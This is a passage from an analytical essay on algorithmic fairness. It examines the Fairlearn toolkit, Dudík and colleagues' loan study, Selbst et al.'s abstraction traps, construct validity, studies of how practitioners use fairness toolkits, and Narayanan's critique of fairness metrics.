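The other kind of error moved in the opposite direction for women. The system approved 32% of the women who would default, down from 37%, which protected some of them from loans they could not repay. For men, that rate rose from 31% to 33%.

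Suppose that 1,000 women apply and 80 of them would default, the same rate as in the data as a whole. The initial model rejects about 248 of the 920 who would repay, and the grid-search model rejects about 294, so 46 more women lose a loan they could have repaid. The grid-search model also approves about 4 fewer women who would default. At the assumed costs, the lender breaks even, because 4 × 11.5 = 46.

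The exchange leaves the women as a group no better or worse off only if defaulting on a loan harms a borrower 11.5 times as much as a wrongful rejection. That ratio might be right for someone who goes bankrupt, but it was an assumption about the lender's costs, and the paper does not estimate the harm to borrowers. Equalized odds also cannot show whether the exchange helps the women, because it compares men's error rates with women's and does not limit how high they can be.

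Dudík and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They had assumed that each kind of error has the same cost for men and women, and their metric treated gaps in wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals as equally serious. They wrote that a more refined analysis would estimate the costs separately for each group and each kind of error.

They also raised legal doubts about the repaired model. It still used features related to age and marital status, which the law regulates. Its training had also used applicants' sex, and legal scholars were still debating whether that was allowed. The paper treats unfairness and legal discrimination as separate problems that a lender must address. Fairlearn's tutorial makes the same distinction, and adds that a lawful system can still raise fairness concerns and that some attempts to make a system fairer may be illegal.

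The study has another limit, which the authors do not discuss. Every application in the data has a record of default or repayment, which suggests that the lender granted all of the loans. If so, the study cannot show how either model would treat the kind of applicant the lender rejected.

### Two meanings of "guarantee"

Dudík and colleagues write that it is impossible to "guarantee fairness". Later in the same paper, they write that retraining is "guaranteed to find" a model that satisfies the chosen metric's constraints. These statements are compatible because the mathematical guarantee covers only the size of a gap, after someone has chosen the metric, the groups and the labels. Fairness in the first statement means avoiding harm to people, which also depends on whether those choices were right and on what happens once the system is in use.

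The loan model shows how much the two can differ, since the gap shrank while more women who would have repaid were denied loans. Fairlearn's FAQ is similarly cautious about whether mitigation can make a model fair. It says the algorithms address only the kinds of unfairness that the supported metrics can quantify, and that users must also consider the setting in which they use the model.

Even the mathematical guarantee is weaker than the loan paper suggests. Agarwal and colleagues proved it only for the randomised mixture and acknowledged that choosing a single classifier could mean "a modest violation of the fairness constraints". The loan study used a single classifier from grid search, so its small gap was an experimental result that the theorem did not guarantee.

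Fairlearn's tutorial gives a less fortunate example. The original loan data are not public, so the tutorial uses records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan and adds an artificial feature to create a disparity between the sexes. It runs the exponentiated-gradient method with a permitted gap of 0.01, then picks one classifier from the resulting mixture to avoid random decisions.

On the test data, that classifier rejected 22.7% of the women who would have paid and 14.5% of the men. It approved 24.8% of the women who would default and 16.1% of the men. The equalized odds difference was therefore almost 0.09, far above the permitted 0.01, though according to the tutorial this was still an improvement on the original model. The theorem does not cover a classifier taken out of the mixture, so a team that deploys one has to measure its error rates separately.

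## Social context in Fairlearn's guidance, 2021–2026

The loan study treated the model's prediction as the lender's decision. At a real bank, a loan officer might overrule the model, or applicants might learn what improves their predictions. Fairlearn's user guide now explains what such simplifications can hide, mostly with ideas from social science. One of its main sources is a critique that used Dudík's algorithm as an example.

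### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists make problems manageable through abstraction. They describe a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and ignore the rest. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that researchers on fair machine learning ignored too much. In their view, fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and software is only one part of those systems. They describe five "traps" that catch people who leave out the social context. Fairlearn's guide has an example of each:

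| Trap | Mistake | Fairlearn's example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that has to be fair | A team predicts whether defendants will reoffend without considering the history of racial bias in criminal justice. |
| Portability | Reusing a tool in a different social setting | A firm screens applicants for IT jobs with an algorithm designed for nursing jobs. |
| Formalism | Taking a formula for the full meaning of fairness | A team looks for a mathematical way to settle a conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. |
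| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes people's behaviour | Loan officers talk less with clients and colleagues because they trust the score. |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution involves technology | Analysts measure internet speeds in a rural area that also has problems with education and infrastructure. |

To illustrate the portability trap, Selbst and colleagues singled out the 2018 paper by Agarwal, Dudík and others, which they described as a "recent well-regarded paper" about building a "fair wrapper" around any classifier. The critics worried that if developers attached the word "fair" to portable code, other people would use it where its assumptions didn't hold. They still called most of the field's individual contributions "excellent on their own terms", and two of the critics, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had worked on fairness algorithms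 themselves.

### Traps that a metric can miss

A classifier can satisfy its fairness constraint even if its developers have fallen into any of the five traps, because the metric is calculated only from predictions, group membership and sometimes labels.

Framing is one example. Suppose a tool recommends pretrial release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. If judges overrule 6 of those recommendations in one group and 18 in the other, and release no one else, the release rates are 54% and 42%. The court's decisions then violate demographic parity even though the tool's recommendations still satisfy it. Selbst and colleagues conclude that no guarantee about a tool extends to the court's decisions unless it accounts for what judges do.

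Ripple effects may appear only after launch. The COMPAS questionnaire, for instance, asked defendants questions such as how many of their friends had been arrested. Defendants could easily guess which answers would count against them and lie, which would make the scores less reliable. Fairlearn's FAQ advises teams to keep monitoring a model in use and check whether the actual harms match the expected ones and whether users have changed how they work with it.

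Measuring the metric again in a new setting reveals part of the portability problem. It would show whether the repurposed nursing algorithm selects men and women for IT jobs at different rates, but not whether equal selection rates are still the right goal. Selbst and colleagues point out that a false positive in résumé screening creates a little extra work for an employer, while a false positive in criminal justice can keep someone in jail.

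Formalism and solutionism are harder still to detect by measurement. Error rates don't show whether a rejected applicant had a chance to correct a mistake in their file, and comparing two versions of a model doesn't show whether an agency needs a model at all. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest considering solutionism first. Before anyone builds a risk tool for pre-trial detention, they would compare it with the existing human process and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default.

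### What the label measures

Fairlearn's guide addresses the choice of label through construct validity, a social science concept it takes from work by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, so researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as pupils' test scores. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the intended construct.

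One of the guide's examples is patient benefit, which health-care systems often measure by the cost of care. Suppose a hospital offers extra help to patients whose care will cost more than $10,000 next year. Two patients are equally ill, but care will cost $12,000 for the one with good access to doctors and $7,000 for the one with poor access. If the hospital uses a model that predicts costs perfectly, it will offer help only to the patient with good access.

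If poor access is common in one group, that group will get too little help. The model still satisfies equalized odds, because it predicts cost without error in both groups. Weerts and colleagues cite a real system that recommended patients for care programmes and was less likely to select Black patients than white patients of similar health.

The guide lists seven aspects of construct validity to examine. Cost would probably look plausible as a measure (face validity), since sicker people tend to need more care. Its content validity is weaker because it reflects access to care as well as illness. Comparing it with an established measure of health (convergent validity) might expose the gap between groups. Consequential validity concerns the effects of acting on the measurement, which here means that patients who got too little care continue to get too little. The other three aspects concern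 whether a measure relates as expected to neighbouring concepts, predicts other relevant outcomes, and leads to hypotheses worth studying.

The guide also treats fairness as a construct, and demographic parity as one way of measuring it. A fairness metric can therefore fail for the same reason the cost of care does. This is perhaps the guide's most useful idea for developers, but the contributors weren't sure that developers could follow it. Fairlearn's notes from a community call in May 2022 record a complaint that the material on construct validity was written more for social scientists, and that on metrics more for computer scientists.

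The guide advises teams to identify stakeholders before measuring anything. These include direct stakeholders, who use or operate the system, and indirect stakeholders, who may be harmed by it without being users or customers. For a fraud detector, the guide lists people whose payments are wrongly flagged, companies that run the payment platforms, and government auditors who check the transactions. Developers who have no process for involving stakeholders may rely on their own experience and overlook harms.

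The groups at risk may include non-demographic ones, such as people who wear head coverings or who walk slowly. Comparing a camera system's performance for men and women would not reveal that it fails for these groups.

### Dudík's talks and the 2023 paper

Dudík has mostly taught this material with others. His webinar with Wallach covered where harms originate and when mitigation algorithms "can and can't be used". At SciPy 2021, a conference on scientific computing in Python, he and seven colleagues gave a tutorial called *Fairness in AI Systems: From Social Context to Practice using Fairlearn*.

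The tutorial's exercise was based on the health-care case that Weerts and colleagues cite. In October 2021, Fairlearn's contributors noted that the exercise used more authentic data than the loan tutorial but had a slightly more artificial task. The loan tutorial's task was realistic, but they considered its data inappropriate, so they planned to add a disclaimer in red.

Dudík's remarks in the project's notes are brief and mostly practical. In Fairlearn's undated *Seed ideas for scenarios*, contributors discussed a taxi company that checks drivers' identities from selfies. Solon Barocas, a researcher on the ethics of machine learning, suggested including some cases where the right answer is not to build the system. Another contributor proposed covering these in discussion notes. Dudík replied, "yes, but zero use cases now." He may have agreed but wanted some working examples first.

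By 2023 the project's stated position included the option of not deploying a system. Weerts, Dudík and their co-authors wrote of "advocating" for this option, a realistic word because the people who build a model often don't decide whether to use it.

The 2023 paper also explains that the maintainers put the advice on social context in the same user guide as the code examples to avoid separating the social and technical sides of fairness. They use the library's data sets for teaching too, and the guide describes fairness problems with several popular ones. In January 2022, interns documenting these data sets concluded that the project probably shouldn't use them at all. The data sets included Adult, the income data from the 2018 experiments.

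### Legal terms and the four-fifths rule

Fairlearn's documentation avoids legal terms such as "protected attribute", which the 2018 paper used, because Weerts and colleagues regard fairness as related to anti-discrimination law but distinct from it. The project also avoids the word "bias", even in the names of algorithms. When contributors added a method that other researchers call "adversarial debiasing", they planned to rename it "adversarial mitigation".

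The main legal idea they wanted to avoid misusing was the four-fifths rule, a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that flags a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, the rule would flag a process with selection rates of 45% and 60%, because the lower rate is 75% of the higher one.

Software developers can easily turn this into a pass mark for demographic parity, but Selbst and colleagues explain that it is only the first step in a legal argument. The employer can respond that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. The person suing can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative.

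Fairlearn calculates the ratio but does not build in the 80% threshold. In their notes from February 2022, the contributors mentioned a report that praised Fairlearn for not fixating on the 80% rule. They decided they should also explain why they left it out, because people expected fairness toolkits to include it. An explanation seems necessary because anyone can still compare Fairlearn's ratio with 0.8.

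### The project in 2026

Fairlearn has been governed independently of Microsoft since 2021. It now has nine maintainers, including Dudík, up from six in 2023. They released version 0.14.0 on 8 June 2026. The FAQ still calls fairness "a sociotechnical problem", and its comparison with other toolkits lists the "sociotechnical framing" of Fairlearn's guidance as part of the project's focus.

The guide covers more kinds of harm than the software can measure. One is erasure, in which a system behaves as if a group or its work did not exist. In the guide's example, a text generator returns nothing when someone asks about female scientists of the 1800s. Fairlearn's metrics don't measure what generated text leaves out. The guide also covers stereotyping, as when a search engine completes a half-typed query with a stereotype.

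Fairlearn's May 2021 priorities included work on text, images and speech. Five years later, the team says in its FAQ that it has "not (yet) looked at" using Fairlearn on image or text data, though this should be possible with a suitable classifier. That is a large gap, since so many people now use systems that generate text and images.

In September 2024, Fairlearn's group for learning materials considered giving mitigation algorithms a lower priority. This would be a considerable change, because Fairlearn started as the code for one such algorithm.

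### How practitioners use the toolkits

The guidance can help only if people read it and act on it. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched eleven practitioners try Fairlearn and IBM's toolkit, AIF360, for the first time. All had encountered fairness problems at work. They first built a model to decide which pupils at Portuguese schools needed tutoring. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored both toolkits and used one to look for unfairness in the model, thinking aloud as they worked.

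Nine of the eleven participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex, and none of them considered that other features might act as proxies. Fairlearn's FAQ warns against this mistake. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to think through the implications of choosing a particular metric or sensitive feature.

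The toolkits also influenced which problem people chose to solve. Seven participants set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category after seeing that the toolkits supported classification better. One said the change made it easier to follow Fairlearn's example notebook. This is close to the formalism trap, because the participants changed the question to suit the available mathematics.

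The short interview may have encouraged copying, but participants said they would do the same at work. In a separate survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution. The researchers acknowledge that their task left little room to ask whether the school should use machine learning at all. They thanked Dudík and three other Fairlearn maintainers for feedback.

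In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues examined whether toolkits change how people think. They interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had already used Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten planned a model to predict hospital readmissions, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then planned a second model to predict the use of medical services.

Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed unfair predictions, compared metrics and suggested remedies. But many participants applied every metric without considering what it meant, or accepted a model once it reached a certain score on metrics they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with four of the nine people with some experience of fairness work and two of the eleven with a lot.

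The study found a lot of box-ticking, but it doesn't show that toolkits cause it. The newcomers had barely considered fairness before they saw a toolkit, so even a superficial check was an improvement. The study also can't isolate the toolkit's effect, because the newcomers had taken a tutorial and answered probing questions too. One said the discussion had changed their perspective more than the software had.

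The findings are less encouraging for Fairlearn's approach in particular. Balayn and colleagues saw no notable difference in how Fairlearn and AIF360 users thought about harm, and they observed that people did not always heed Fairlearn's warnings. With so few participants, they could have missed a modest effect, but they found no sign that the sociotechnical guidance made Fairlearn's users more reflective.

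Contact with other people seemed to matter more. All ten participants who had worked with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged their choice of metric by the model's particular use. One participant, whose company had invited a Fairlearn developer to run workshops, remembered the message that putting fairness into code is no use without understanding. On this evidence, Dudík and his colleagues may achieve more through tutorials than by adding pages to the guide.

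Changing the vocabulary also has limits. Some participants understood "bias" only as a statistical skew, such as noise from a blood-pressure machine, which supports Fairlearn's decision to avoid the word. But Fairlearn's preferred term, "sensitive feature", also caused confusion. Deng and colleagues suggest that toolkits link their documentation to specific laws so that developers talk to their legal departments. Fairlearn could do this without treating a metric as a legal test.

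### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and then, disillusioned, moved on to other subjects. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that researchers should study whole "algorithmic bureaucracies", the organisations that use software to help make decisions. He thinks an algorithm's statistical properties reveal little about what happens to people.

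One of his examples is Kentucky, where judges began to use risk scores when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. A check of the algorithm alone would have missed the difference between counties.

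Narayanan also objects that fairness metrics only compare groups. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still ask whether it is just to jail someone for a crime they might commit. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video interview, one hiring tool gave the applicant a much higher score. A tool that is equally useless for every group can pass a bias audit, and Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its hiring tool predicts job performance.

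Fairlearn's documents already acknowledge much of this. The guide tells developers to consider institutions, incentives and local decision-making as part of the problem. The FAQ says that collecting better data or monitoring a system may help more than changing how the model is trained. The 2023 paper says that the right choice may be not to deploy the system.

The clearest remaining disagreement is over whether to use fairness metrics as constraints. Narayanan and his textbook co-authors hold that the metrics are at best diagnostic tools and should "never be treated as constraints". The 2018 algorithm uses them as constraints, and Fairlearn still includes it.

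"Never" seems too strong. When a team has studied the setting and traced a harmful disparity to the model, a constraint is a reasonable way to reduce it, if the team then checks what happens to the people affected. The loan study shows why that check is necessary. Narayanan himself credits public pressure over discrimination with some successes, such as Amazon scrapping a gender-biased résumé screener, but he says it is unclear whether fairness work elsewhere makes injustice worse or is merely ineffective.

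His objection is harder to answer when it comes to methods. Fairlearn's guide advises developers to look beyond the model, but the library gives them working code for the model and no tools for studying how judges or loan officers respond to a score. Most of the people Deng and colleagues watched simply copied the code.
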